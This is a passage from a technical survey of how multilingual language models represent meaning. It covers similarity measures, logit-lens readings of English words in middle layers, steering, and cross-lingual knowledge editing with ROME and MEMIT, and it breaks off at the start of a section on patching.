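Similarity followed a U-shaped pattern from early to late layers in Qwen and Gemma, but not in Llama. Researchers use the term "U-shaped" inconsistently. Taken literally, it means that similarity was lowest in the middle layers, which is the opposite of what the concept-space view predicts and of the inverted U that Holmström and colleagues found in Qwen3. However, *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) uses "U-shaped" for a pattern in which Hebrew and English are most similar in the middle layers. The label is therefore weak evidence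 for either view, and Llama's different pattern is a reason not to generalise from one model.

### Separable language directions

Cosine can compare directions as well as sentences. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues asked whether a model represents each difference between two languages independently of other differences. They call two concepts causally separable if changing one doesn't affect the distribution of the other. For example, changing English to French should not change "king" to "queen".

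They estimated directions from the output layer's token vectors (the rows of W). For English to French, they subtracted the vector for each English word from the vector for its French translation and averaged the differences. They then compared directions u and v using an adjusted dot product:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

Σ is the covariance of the token vectors. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot, so a few dominant dimensions no longer determine the result. In theory, the product of two separable concepts is near zero.

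The study covered all 28 pairs of eight languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly perpendicular. Directions that share a language overlap because both contain that language's vector. For example, if English, French and German are perpendicular vectors e, f and g of equal length, the cosine between f − e and g − e is 0.5.

The remaining overlap tended to follow linguistic relationships. For example, the Italian-to-Portuguese direction partly separated French text from Spanish text, while the German-to-English direction did not. Within the Germanic and Romance families, the four languages formed a rough tetrahedron, with more closely related languages closer together.

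Near-perpendicular directions are not strong evidence of separability by themselves, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge this and rely more on which pairs of directions overlap. Adding a language direction to the model's states shifted the odds of individual words as expected, but gave little control over the text the model generated.

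All eight languages in the study were Germanic or Romance, so it doesn't show how much Chinese or Arabic overlaps with English. If similar languages overlap more, both should overlap less with English than French does. The method would be hard to apply to Arabic because it uses only single-token words, and many tokenisers split Arabic words. The method measures how a model distinguishes languages, so it doesn't show whether the model represents a fact or concept in the same way in each.

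### From similarity to use

RSA and CKA scores support level (c) if they are clearly higher than the scores for shuffled pairings and for sentences that match only in form. Cosine similarity and retrieval scores come closer to testing level (d), because a large rotation between the two languages' hidden states would lower them. But both measures summarise the whole hidden state, so two languages can score well overall and still represent one property, such as truth, along different directions. Testing whether they represent that property along the same direction requires a probe or an intervention.

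High similarity can't show that a model uses the same representation in both languages, because these measures don't test how later layers use a hidden state. Even models that share no weights can score high. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) reports only slightly lower CKA between separate single-language models than within bilingual ones, in a comparison that included English and Chinese. The similarity between the separate models must come from learning similar relationships among sentences.

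Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors for each English sentence's translations in six languages, then removed the component along that average from the vectors for the English sentence and its paraphrase. The similarity between the two fell substantially. This suggests that some of the meaning lies along the same directions in English as in the other languages, although the average doesn't show how much Arabic or Chinese contributed. The result doesn't show that the model relies on those directions, because the researchers changed the vectors after recording them and didn't test the effect on the model's output. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* did test the output, and found that features weren't consistently more exchangeable between languages when CKA was higher.

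## Reading intermediate layers as words

A similarity score doesn't show what the hidden states represent. One way to find out is to turn a middle-layer state into words with the model's own output layer. In models trained mostly on English, the result is often an English word, even when the input and output are both in Chinese. This is the main evidence for the English-intermediary view.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

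A model normally applies its output layer only to the last hidden state. But hidden states have the same length in every layer, so a researcher can apply the output layer to an earlier one and see which words it favours. This is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, saves the hidden state h at the last token in some layer, and calculates:

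p = softmax(W norm(h))

Here W is the output matrix and norm is the model's final rescaling. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* ("flower") without one. The final layer correctly ranked 花 first, but middle layers ranked "flower" first, although the prompt contained no English.

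The lens detects only the part of a hidden state that affects the output scores. Suppose the vocabulary had two tokens, "flower" with the row (1, 0, 0) and 花 with the row (0, 1, 0), and the rescaled hidden state was (3, 2, 10). The scores would be 3 and 2, so the lens would give "flower" a probability of e³ / (e³ + e²), or 73%. The third number is the largest, but it has no effect on this result. It could record that the answer must be in Chinese, and later layers could use it to produce 花.

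Earlier layers may also store information in a form that the output layer can't read, which makes the results of the logit lens meaningless. The tuned lens addresses this by first fitting a correction for each layer:

p = softmax(W norm(Ah + b))

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. Training adjusts them so that the corrected state predicts the model's final hidden state, while the model stays unchanged. However, the correction can hide an intermediate step in English. If the middle layers always favoured "flower" shortly before the model wrote 花, the correction could learn to turn "flower" into 花. Wendler and colleagues used the plain logit lens for this reason.

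### English words in Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama-2, whose mostly English training text was 0.13% Chinese. They chose Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations. The models had to translate words into Chinese from French, German or Russian, repeat a Chinese word, or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. At every layer, they recorded the probability of the correct Chinese word and of its English translation.

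In translation and gap-filling, neither the English nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers, where the lens's predictions were spread almost evenly over all 32,000 tokens. The probability of the English word then rose sharply. The probability of the Chinese word overtook it later and spiked in the last five layers. The results were similar when the target language was German, French or Russian, and in Mistral-7B.

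The exception was repeating a Chinese word, where Chinese rose alongside English. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenisation may be responsible, because all the Chinese words were single tokens, but only 13% of the Russian ones were. The detour through English may be less pronounced when the model has a single token for the word it needs.

They also measured how strongly the hidden states pointed in the directions the output layer uses to score tokens, compared with a typical token's own output vector. In Llama-2-70B, this was about 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% over the last ten layers as Chinese replaced English. Most of a middle-layer state therefore had little to do with the word the lens displayed.

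Wendler and colleagues concluded that the middle layers work with concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the training data contained much more English. On this account, the model doesn't translate the prompt into English before processing it. The measurements are consistent with this account, but English words could still be a real step in the computation. The hidden states have room for other information, but the measurements don't show what it is or whether the model depends on the English component.

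### Content words and function words

Translating single words is an unusual task, so *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) had four other models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word a model wrote, GPT-4o judged whether an English equivalent appeared among the words that the logit lens read from that model's layers. The table gives the results for Mandarin and the average number of tokens each model's tokeniser used for a set of Mandarin words.

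| Model | Main training languages | Tokens per Mandarin word | Words with an English equivalent in the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 1.41 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 3.52 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 1.80 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 1.47 | 41% |

English words were less common in the intermediate layers of the models trained on more languages. Tokenisation doesn't explain this pattern, because Gemma's tokeniser split the Mandarin words least, yet Gemma had the most English. Of the four models, only Aya had Chinese among its main training languages.

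The percentages count a word if an acceptable English equivalent appeared, even if Chinese words appeared as well, so they don't show that English dominated the layers. The study also had no baseline for accidental matches, which are likely when a judge can choose from a long list of words and accept close synonyms. Schut and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand, but that doesn't measure how often a match would occur by chance. Comparing each Mandarin word with the list from an unrelated sentence would measure this.

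Nouns and verbs often appeared in English, but in Llama and Aya, prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did. For example, when Llama wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun", but no English for *le* or *du*. Part of the difference may come from how words were matched to English, since *du* means "of the" and has no single-word equivalent. But Dutch *en*, which means "and", also didn't appear in English in one example. These results don't fit the idea that a model composes a whole sentence in English and then translates it.

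### Steering and mixing hidden states

Schut and colleagues tested whether these representations affect what a model writes. For each of a set of topics, such as animals, they made a vector by subtracting the hidden states for contrasting sentences from those for sentences containing the topic word. They then added this vector to the model's hidden states during generation. A second vector made the model more likely to write in the intended language. They counted steering as successful if the text contained the topic word and remained coherent.

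Topic vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even better than vectors made from sentences in the output language. This may be because sentences in a model's strongest language give a more accurate estimate of a direction that all the languages share. The English advantage therefore doesn't rule out a universal representation, although Schut and colleagues argue that such a representation would have made every language's vectors equally effective. Vectors for the same topic had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 across languages, which is very high for a space with thousands of dimensions. The success of English vectors in other languages is evidence for shared directions (level d), but their advantage over the other vectors is weak evidence for an English-centred space.

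Schut and colleagues also mixed the hidden states for the same question in two languages, using questions about capital cities:

h = α h(Mandarin) + (1 − α) h(English)

As α changed, accuracy generally stayed between the model's accuracies in the two languages, and the models tended to answer in English. The researchers take this as a sign that the languages share a representation of the fact. But the mixture would probably also work if the model stored the fact separately for each language. The mixture would then contain a weakened signal for "Ottawa" and another for 渥太华, and the stronger one would determine the answer. The model would still score well because the researchers accepted the correct city in either language.

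### The semantic hub hypothesis

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that a model's middle layers place inputs with similar meanings close together, whatever their language, and that the lens can read this shared space most easily in the model's dominant language. They tested Llama-3 on ordinary sentences from Chinese Wikipedia. From about layer 17 of 32 until layer 31, the hidden states favoured the English translation of the next Chinese word over the Chinese word itself. The pattern Wendler and colleagues found is therefore not limited to artificial word tasks.

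Wu and colleagues then tried to change the tone of Chinese text with English words. They took the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" at layer 17, multiplied it by five and added the result to the model's states as the model continued Chinese product reviews. For comparison, they did the same with 好 ("good") and 坏 ("bad"). A higher score in the table means more positive text.

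| Model and intended change | No steering | Chinese words | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, more negative | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3, more positive | 0.178 | 0.153 | 0.179 |
| Llama-2, more negative | 0.223 | 0.117 | 0.156 |
| Llama-2, more positive | 0.223 | 0.359 | 0.227 |

These results are weaker than Wu and colleagues suggest when they call steering across languages consistently successful. English words had almost no effect when the aim was to make the text more positive. They made the text more negative, but in Llama-3 the change of 0.017 was smaller than the typical variation between runs, about 0.03. When the aim was more positive text, Chinese words moved Llama-3 in the wrong direction. They made Llama-2's text much more positive, but also made some of it highly unnatural.

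English words had a much clearer effect on computer code. Adding the difference between the output vectors for "start" and "end" changed up to 67% of calls to Python's range function from one argument to two. This shows that a direction taken from English words can influence output other than English prose, but it is only indirect evidence about Chinese.

### Models with other dominant languages

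If the lens finds English because of the training data, other languages should appear in models trained mostly on other languages. Wu and colleagues tested this with Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese. They estimated how typical each token is of each language and combined this with the lens's probabilities:

p(language | h) ∝ sum over tokens w of p(language | w) × p(w | h)

When Baichuan-2 processed English text, its earlier and middle layers favoured Chinese tokens, and English tokens dominated only near the final layer, so the language a model passes through in its intermediate layers need not be English.

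BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mixture of languages, showed no clear language in its middle layers, where the closest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. Yet in a separate test on 5,260 pairs of translated English and Chinese sentences, BLOOM's middle-layer states were more similar for translations than for unrelated sentences, as in the other models. Languages can therefore share structure in a model's middle layers even when the lens produces no recognisable words there.

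*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2 with two Japanese models. Swallow is a version of Llama-2 with further training on mostly Japanese text, and LLM-jp was trained on equal amounts of Japanese and English. When the task was in Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers favoured English, Swallow's favoured a mixture of English and Japanese, and LLM-jp's favoured Japanese. LLM-jp's middle layers gave Japanese a higher probability than English when the target language was Chinese, but a lower one when it was French.

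Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model uses whichever of its dominant languages is closer to the target. The Chinese result may also be due to the characters that Japanese and Chinese words often share. Swallow didn't fit this pattern when translating between French and Chinese, because it gave Japanese more probability when the target was French than when it was Chinese.

They also asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the month the Japanese school year begins. They report that the middle layers first favoured answers that fitted the culture of the dominant language, and later layers corrected them. If this holds up, the dominant language affects more than vocabulary, because translating the question wouldn't change the month. But the set of questions was small, and middle layers may contain unfinished answers in any language. Asking the same question about Japan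 in English would show whether the early mistake depends on the question's language.

Bayazit and colleagues add results for Aya-23-8B, a smaller version of the Aya model above. They used 16,146 translation prompts covering nine languages, including Arabic and Chinese, with English as neither source nor target. English words remained fairly probable in Llama-2-7B, less so in Aya-23-8B and less again in Apertus-8B, where the target language also became dominant at an earlier layer. The models also differ in general ability, scoring 28%, 40% and 53% respectively on the INCLUDE exam questions, so the share of English in their training data may not be the only cause.

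### Three readings of the same hidden states

In their main experiment, Bayazit and colleagues tested whether the language a hidden state appears to be in depends on the method used to read it. They read the same middle-layer states with the logit lens, the tuned lens and a Gaussian mixture model (GMM). Across all their experiments, they used up to 12 models and 27 languages.

For the two lenses, they generated short pieces of text from each layer's predictions and used a separate program to identify the language. The GMM doesn't produce any words. It describes each language, in each layer, by the average of its typical hidden states and how much they vary, using states from up to 100 prompts per language. Given a new state h, the probability of a language is:

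q(language) = N(h for that language) / sum of N(h) over all languages

N(h) is the density at h of the bell-shaped distribution fitted to a language's states, so a state close to that language's typical states gets a high probability for that language.

On exam questions in ten non-English languages, the logit lens gave much more weight to English than the other two methods did. The gap between the logit lens and the GMM was especially clear in Llama 3.1. In some layers, the lens still strongly favoured English while the GMM already favoured the language of the question. In Apertus, both methods gave English little weight in late layers.

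Both methods can be right about the same state, because the GMM identifies the kind of text that usually produces it and the logit lens identifies the word that the output layer would favour at that point. In the earlier example, the logit lens gave "flower" a probability of 73% for the state (3, 2, 10). Suppose that states from English text average (3, 1, 0), states from Chinese text average (2, 2, 10), and each number has a variance of 1. The squared distance from the state is 101 to the English average and 1 to the Chinese average. The GMM would classify the state as Chinese with near certainty, because it uses the third number, which the logit lens ignores. A tuned lens might give 花 instead of "flower" if similar states usually lead to 花 in the final layer.

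The GMM also found signs of English in some models, including Aya-23-8B, whose states temporarily looked more English partway through the layers. So not every sign of English comes from the logit lens. In Apertus, states that didn't match the language of the question almost always resembled another non-English language. OLMo-2, an open model trained mostly on English, kept the languages clearly separate in nearly every layer according to the GMM, even though the logit lens showed a bias towards English.

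The GMM showed languages mixing earlier than the lenses did, possibly in part because Bayazit and colleagues kept only the directions that account for 98% of the variation in the hidden states. The same step discarded nearly all information about language in the middle layers of the Qwen3 and BLOOM models that Holmström and colleagues studied. Bayazit and colleagues didn't test those models, so the same loss is only a possibility here.

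In OLMo-2 and Apertus, the GMM and the logit lens often gave different languages at every checkpoint from 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens. The subject of the questions and the training that turns a model into an assistant made much less difference. A longer list of candidate languages also spreads the probability more thinly, so percentages from studies that used different languages are not directly comparable.

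Bayazit and colleagues didn't alter any hidden states, so they couldn't test whether the signs of English affect the output. Most of their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### How script limits the tests

The simplest way to use the logit lens is to compare the first token of the answer in each language, which works only if those tokens differ. Wendler and colleagues dropped French words such as *photographier* that began with the same token as their English equivalents. This left 56 French words, compared with 139 Chinese ones in the same task. Most Chinese text is also hard to use. Wu and colleagues needed tokens that were complete Chinese words with single-token English translations, and in their example sentence 今天是开心的一天 ("today is a happy day"), only 今天 ("today") qualified. The results therefore come mainly from common words and may not apply to names or technical terms.

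Arabic and English words don't normally begin with the same token, but when an Arabic word is split into several tokens, the first one gives little indication of which word it is. If a tokeniser splits Arabic into bytes, for example, every letter of the standard alphabet starts with one of two bytes.

The lens may also favour English because an English word can have its own token when its Arabic equivalent does not. Suppose a vocabulary contains "flower" but splits the Arabic زهرة into letters. The output matrix then has a row for "flower" but none for زهرة. A state that represented the concept equally well for both languages could still match "flower" better than ز, which begins many unrelated words.

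Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer at the same layer. This distinguishes Japanese 原則 from Chinese 原则 ("principle"), which share their first character. A word split into several tokens still has no row of its own in the output matrix.

Only one of the five studies, by Bayazit and colleagues, includes Arabic. Its main comparison of methods averages across languages, so it doesn't show whether the methods disagree more in Arabic than in Chinese. There is therefore much less evidence that English appears in the middle layers for Arabic than for Chinese.

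### Interpreting an English word in a middle layer

When the logit lens gives "flower" for a Chinese prompt, the hidden state matches the output vector for "flower" better than any other token's. If it also gives "flower" for an Arabic prompt and an English one, all three hidden states match that same vector best. This is some evidence for a shared direction (level d), but only for the word the model is about to produce. The rest of the hidden state could still differ greatly between the languages.

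The English word doesn't show that the model has translated the prompt, or that it needs English to answer. To test this, a researcher could remove the component for "flower" from the middle layers and see whether the model still writes 花. If it does, and the later layers have not restored the component, "flower" was a by-product. If it doesn't, the researcher would also need to remove an equally large component in another direction, to check that the failure is specific to "flower".

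## Editing a fact in one language and asking in another

Researchers can also change a model's weights, which affects all its later answers rather than a single run. Suppose an edit makes a model give Turing's birthplace as "Manchester" in English. The Arabic answer should also change to مانشستر (Manchester) if the model stores the fact once for all languages, but it should stay لندن (London) if the model stores a separate copy for each language.

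This reasoning assumes that the edit changes the stored fact itself. But an edit might change only how the model answers English questions. The Arabic answer would then stay the same even if both languages relied on the same stored fact.

### How ROME and MEMIT change the weights

The best-known editing methods are ROME (rank-one model editing) and its successor MEMIT (mass-editing memory in a transformer). Both change the feed-forward part of one or more middle layers. This part has two weight matrices. The first helps turn the hidden state into a longer vector, called a key. The second, W, turns the key k into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the hidden state. ROME treats W as a memory in which the key identifies a subject, such as Turing, and the value encodes facts about him.

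An edit takes three steps. ROME first places "Alan Turing" after several random pieces of text and averages the keys at the last token of the name. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Manchester" when v* replaces the normal value at that token. Finally, it changes W so that k produces v*, while disturbing other keys as little as possible:

W′ = W + r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where r = v* − Wk

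Here r is the change the edit makes to the value for Turing. C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, and it steers the edit away from directions that many other keys use.

The Arabic question produces a different key, k₂, at the end of آلان تورنغ. With the new weights, its value is:

W′k₂ = Wk₂ + αr, where α = (kᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

α is the proportion of the edit that reaches the Arabic question. If the two keys are identical, α is 1. If k = (1, 0), k₂ = (0.1, 1) and C is the identity matrix, α is 0.1.

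MEMIT can edit thousands of facts at once. It spreads the changes over several layers and computes the best compromise between the new facts and the old ones, so it doesn't fit each new fact exactly.

### Consistency and sharing in CLIKE

Ifergan and colleagues built a dataset called CLIKE to compare how often a model gets the same fact right in two languages with how often editing a fact in one language also changes it in the other. It contains about 35,000 Wikidata facts in 13 languages, including English, Chinese and Arabic. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Bach, birth city and Leipzig. Every relation has three wordings in each language, which language models drafted and translators or native speakers corrected. The model completes a sentence such as "Bach was born in the city of".

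The four main models each have about 7 billion parameters. BLOOM is multilingual, Qwen-7B is mainly Chinese and English, and Llama-2 and Mistral are mainly English. For any two languages, the researchers calculated two conditional probabilities:

consistency = P(the model knows the fact in language 2, given that it knows it in language 1)

sharing = P(the new answer appears in language 2, given that the edit worked in language 1)

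For example, if 90 edits work in Arabic and 9 of them also produce the new answer in Chinese, sharing from Arabic to Chinese is 10%. In practice, both scores are averages over the different wordings of each fact.

Ifergan and colleagues edited 500 facts per language that the model already knew, replacing each answer with a false one from the same relation. These are some of the results with MEMIT, with consistency first and sharing second:

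| Known or edited in | Asked in | BLOOM | Qwen-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 53% / 42% | 26% / 44% | 50% / 40% |
| English | Chinese | 28% / 5% | 14% / 2% | 8% / 1% |
| English | Arabic | 23% / 2% | 2% / 0% | 8% / 1% |
| Chinese | English | 51% / 2% | 23% / 2% | 44% / 2% |
| Chinese | Arabic | 33% / 1% | 3% / 0% | 56% / 1% |
| Arabic | English | 62% / 1% | 29% / 2% | 29% / 1% |
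| Arabic | Chinese | 55% / 5% | 52% / 1% | 42% / 2% |

Edits spread well between English and French but hardly at all among English, Chinese and Arabic. Across all language pairs with different scripts, BLOOM averaged 36% consistency and 8.4% sharing, the highest of any model on both measures. Qwen-7B produced a fair number of facts correctly in Chinese, but they were largely different from the ones it produced correctly in English, and edits made in one language rarely carried over to the other.

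The contrast between agreement on facts and transfer of edits was sharpest among Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic, which often agreed in every model except Qwen. When Mistral knew a fact in Hebrew, it also knew it in Chinese 72% of the time, yet only 1% of its Hebrew edits appeared in Chinese. However, it knew only 4% of all the facts in Hebrew, 7% in Chinese and 9% in Arabic. These were presumably the easiest facts, which a model would tend to know in several languages even if it stored each language's facts entirely separately.

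Script was the strongest predictor of sharing in every model. In Mistral, pairs of languages with the same script averaged 37.6% sharing. Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian shared more with one another than with Latin-script languages, even though they were less consistent with one another. Exceptions included 28% sharing from Italian to Hindi in BLOOM.

Further training on Chinese and English barely helped edits carry over between the two languages. A version of Llama-2 trained this way gave the new answer in Chinese after 4% of English edits, and in English after 2% of Chinese edits. In the original model, both figures were 1%.

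### A mistaken 150%

The abstract of the 2024 preprint by Ifergan and colleagues contains a widely quotable claim that complete sharing could raise accuracy in a model's best language by up to 150% on average. The results don't support this. On average, the models knew 42.5% of the facts in at least one language and 27.6% in their best one, so the gain would be:

(42.5 − 27.6) / 27.6 = 54%

The abstract of the version that Ifergan and colleagues published in 2025 still has the 150% figure, although the results section gives a gain of up to 53%. The 150% figure probably comes from confusing "150% of" with "150% more", since 42.5 is 154% of 27.6. A table in the same paper also lists a rise from 38% to 96% as an increase of 252%, when 96 is 252% of 38.

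### Facts that start in Chinese

CLIKE uses matched facts from an international database, which may favour subjects that are better known in English. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, started from Chinese instead. They had the model DeepSeek-R1 write 1,010 facts about subjects such as Chinese literature and history, along with English versions, and people then reviewed them. The researchers edited 1,000 facts at a time. With MEMIT, Llama-3-8B gave the new answers at these rates:

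| Edited in | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63% | 20% |
| English | 44% | 75% |
| Both | 63% | 73% |

Most of the apparent 44% spread of edits from English to Chinese is probably an artefact, because the score counts matching tokens and an answer can match some of them by accident. Another editing method, PMET, scored 20% in English after English edits, which suggests that it barely worked, yet it scored 43% in Chinese. The model would therefore probably score about 43% in Chinese and 20% in English without any effective edit, which would mean that almost nothing spread in either direction.

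Hu and colleagues also found that the changes made by Chinese and English edits were nearly perpendicular, and that editing in both languages produced almost exactly the sum of the two changes. They take this as evidence that the model stores its knowledge in separate subspaces. But unrelated directions are usually nearly perpendicular, and MEMIT produces nearly the sum of the two changes whenever the Chinese and English keys have little in common. Both findings confirm that the edits are independent, but they don't show that the original knowledge is.

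### Why an edit may fail to spread

The main objection to all these experiments is that an edit may stay in one language because of the editing method. The clearest evidence comes from tests within a single language. Ifergan and colleagues also edited facts by fine-tuning, or training the model briefly on the new answer. In BLOOM, 99% of the English edits worked on the exact wording used in training, but the new answer appeared for only 6% of English paraphrases. For Chinese, the paraphrase figure was 1%. If an edit's failure to carry over showed that facts were stored separately, BLOOM would need separate stores for "Bach was born in the city of" and "The birth city of Bach is", which is implausible.

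MEMIT does much better on this check. In BLOOM, its edits worked on 82% of paraphrases in English, 63% in Chinese and 72% in Arabic, so general weakness can't explain why so few carried over between languages. In Qwen-7B, though, Chinese edits worked on only 18% of Chinese paraphrases and Arabic edits on 15% of Arabic ones, so their low transfer to other languages is weak evidence of separate representations. The English edits in Qwen-7B are better evidence, since they worked on 72% of English paraphrases but only 2% of Chinese ones.

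Ifergan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between the results of the different methods, so the methods mostly give the same results about which pairs of languages share most. However, they could all underestimate sharing between scripts for the same reason.

One possible reason is how the languages spell names. ROME and MEMIT attach the new fact to the key at the end of the subject's name. "Alan Turing" is spelled the same in English and French, so the two keys are probably similar and α should be high. The Arabic name has different tokens, so an edit could spread to French but not to Arabic even if the model retrieved the original fact from the same place in all three languages. This would also help explain why 44% of English edits in Qwen-7B appeared in French, although the model knew only 26% of its English facts in French. The edits must have supplied some French answers that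 the model previously got wrong.

The choice of facts also affects the results. Ifergan and colleagues edited facts that the model got right in the first language, whether or not it got them right in the second. Of the facts BLOOM got right in English, it got only 23% right in Arabic, so many English edits had no correct Arabic answer to replace. But this can't explain the result in the opposite direction, where BLOOM got 62% of its Arabic facts right in English and only 1% of the edits carried over to English.

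### Where a fact is and where an edit works

ROME edits layers chosen with the help of causal tracing, a method for locating a fact in a model. For example, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. If restoring the original feed-forward outputs in a few neighbouring layers then raises the probability to 0.462, those layers have recovered half of what the noise removed, so they appear to carry much of the fact.

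Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing a fact works best where tracing locates it. They used 652 English facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13), and most other layers showed almost no relationship. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

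ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found that tracing also explained little of the variation with other editing methods and other measures of success. Even when they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, the tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation.

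Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has gathered in others. If so, an English edit might add "Manchester" on top of a record that still contains "London". The model could use that record for both languages and still answer "London" in Arabic, because the Arabic key doesn't trigger the override. They tested only English, so they don't show that this happens between languages, but their results mean that a successful edit doesn't prove that the original record has changed.

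### Edits that barely arrive and edits in the wrong direction

*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an edit can fail. It may have little effect in the other language, or it may move the hidden state there in the wrong direction.

Let r₁ be the change that an English edit makes and r₂ the change that an edit made directly in Chinese would make. The English edit delivers αr₁ to the Chinese question, which needs r₂. Verma and colleagues split r₂ into a part along r₁ and a part perpendicular to it:

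r₂ = γr₁ + r⊥

The squared gap between what the Chinese question needs and what it gets, relative to the size of the English edit, is then:

|r₂ − αr₁|² / |r₁|² = (γ − α)² + |r⊥|² / |r₁|²

The first term is small if the right amount of the edit transfers to the other language. The second term is the directional mismatch, which changing r₁ cannot remove.

The researchers edited facts in English in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, then asked about them in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. The study did not include Arabic, though Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script. They also tried to make edits carry over better between languages by training layers 16 to 25 of Llama so that the hidden states at the end of a subject's name became more similar across translations and less similar across different facts. The table shows results for ROME edits in layer 20 before and after this alignment. An edit counts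 as a success if the new answer becomes more probable than the original one.

| Asked in | α, before → after | Directional mismatch (length of r⊥ relative to r₁), before → after | Success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 → 0.858 | 0.913 → 0.861 | 73% → 61% |
| Hindi | 0.025 → 0.618 | 0.901 → 0.952 | 50% → 50% |
| Urdu | 0.015 → 0.517 | 0.882 → 0.941 | 47% → 59% |
| Chinese | 0.086 → 0.579 | 0.966 → 0.960 | 34% → 40% |

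Before alignment, less than a tenth of the edit reached Hindi, Urdu or Chinese. But direction was the larger problem. For Chinese, γ was 0.297, so the average figures give:

(0.297 − 0.086)² + 0.966² = 0.045 + 0.933 = 0.978

Differences in direction account for about 95% of the squared gap. Alignment greatly increased how much of the edit transferred to the other language but left the mismatch in direction almost unchanged. Editing success rose in Urdu and Chinese, hardly changed in Hindi and fell in German. Alignment also lowered XNLI accuracy by 4 to 8 points in every language.

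Verma and colleagues also checked whether they had edited the wrong layer. For each of 82 facts, they chose whichever of seven layers gave the smallest mismatch. The average mismatch was still between 0.77 and 0.80.

The success rates are harder to interpret than the geometry. ROME's English edits succeeded in only 51% of cases in English, fewer than in German. The measure also counts cases in which the model already preferred the false answer before the edit, so 50% in Hindi doesn't mean that half of the edits carried over to Hindi. The results are clearer for AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT whose edits avoid the directions that existing keys use heavily. Its English edits succeeded in 97% of cases in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu.

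The geometry only weakly predicts which individual edits will fail. The rank correlation between the size of the gap and the loss from editing in English rather than in the language of the question was between 0.11 and 0.22.

A large directional mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the model stores facts separately for each language. ROME finds r₁ by making "Manchester" more probable and r₂ by making 曼彻斯特 more probable. Layer 20 of 32 is late enough that part of each change may affect which word the model writes rather than its record of where Turing was born. The search can also have many solutions, so two edits of the same fact from different English wordings might differ considerably. That difference is the right baseline for the mismatch between English and Chinese. Verma and colleagues say that their results don't rule out shared multilingual representations.

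### What the spread of an edit can establish

The firmest conclusion is that, with the methods tested, we can't assume that correcting or removing a fact in English also corrects or removes it in Chinese or Arabic. The evidence for Arabic comes only from Ifergan and colleagues, whose models date from 2022 and 2023 and are very small by current standards. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B are newer but just as small, so we don't know how far edits carry over between languages in today's strongest models.

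An edit that spreads to another language is more informative than one that doesn't. If an English edit changes the Arabic answer without changing unrelated facts, both answers must depend on the edited weights, and the added value must work in both languages. If only the English answer changes, the model may store the fact separately for each language, the edit may be an override that only English triggers, or the model may fail to match the Arabic name with the English one. The low figures for Chinese and Arabic are therefore consistent with separate stores but not strong evidence for them. Von Rad and colleagues switched off neurons instead of editing facts and also found limited sharing between English and Arabic, though better tokenisation roughly tripled it.

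A stricter test would use only facts that the model knows in both languages, and only edits that also work on paraphrases in the first language. Researchers could then ask the Arabic question twice, once with آلان تورنغ and once with "Alan Turing" in Latin letters. If only the second question produced the edited answer, مانشستر (Manchester), the edit would have failed to carry over because of the name, and the two languages could still share the rest of the computation. If neither did, it would be more plausible that the model stores the fact separately in each language, though the edit might instead be an override that only English wording triggers.

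## Exchanging internal states between languages

When an edited fact fails to spread to another language, the cause may be the editing method. Patching avoids this problem because it copies a hidden state from one run into another without changing the model's weights. If a state from a Chinese prompt works the same way in an English run, the two languages' states are exchangeable at that point, which is level (e).

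### One patch, step by step

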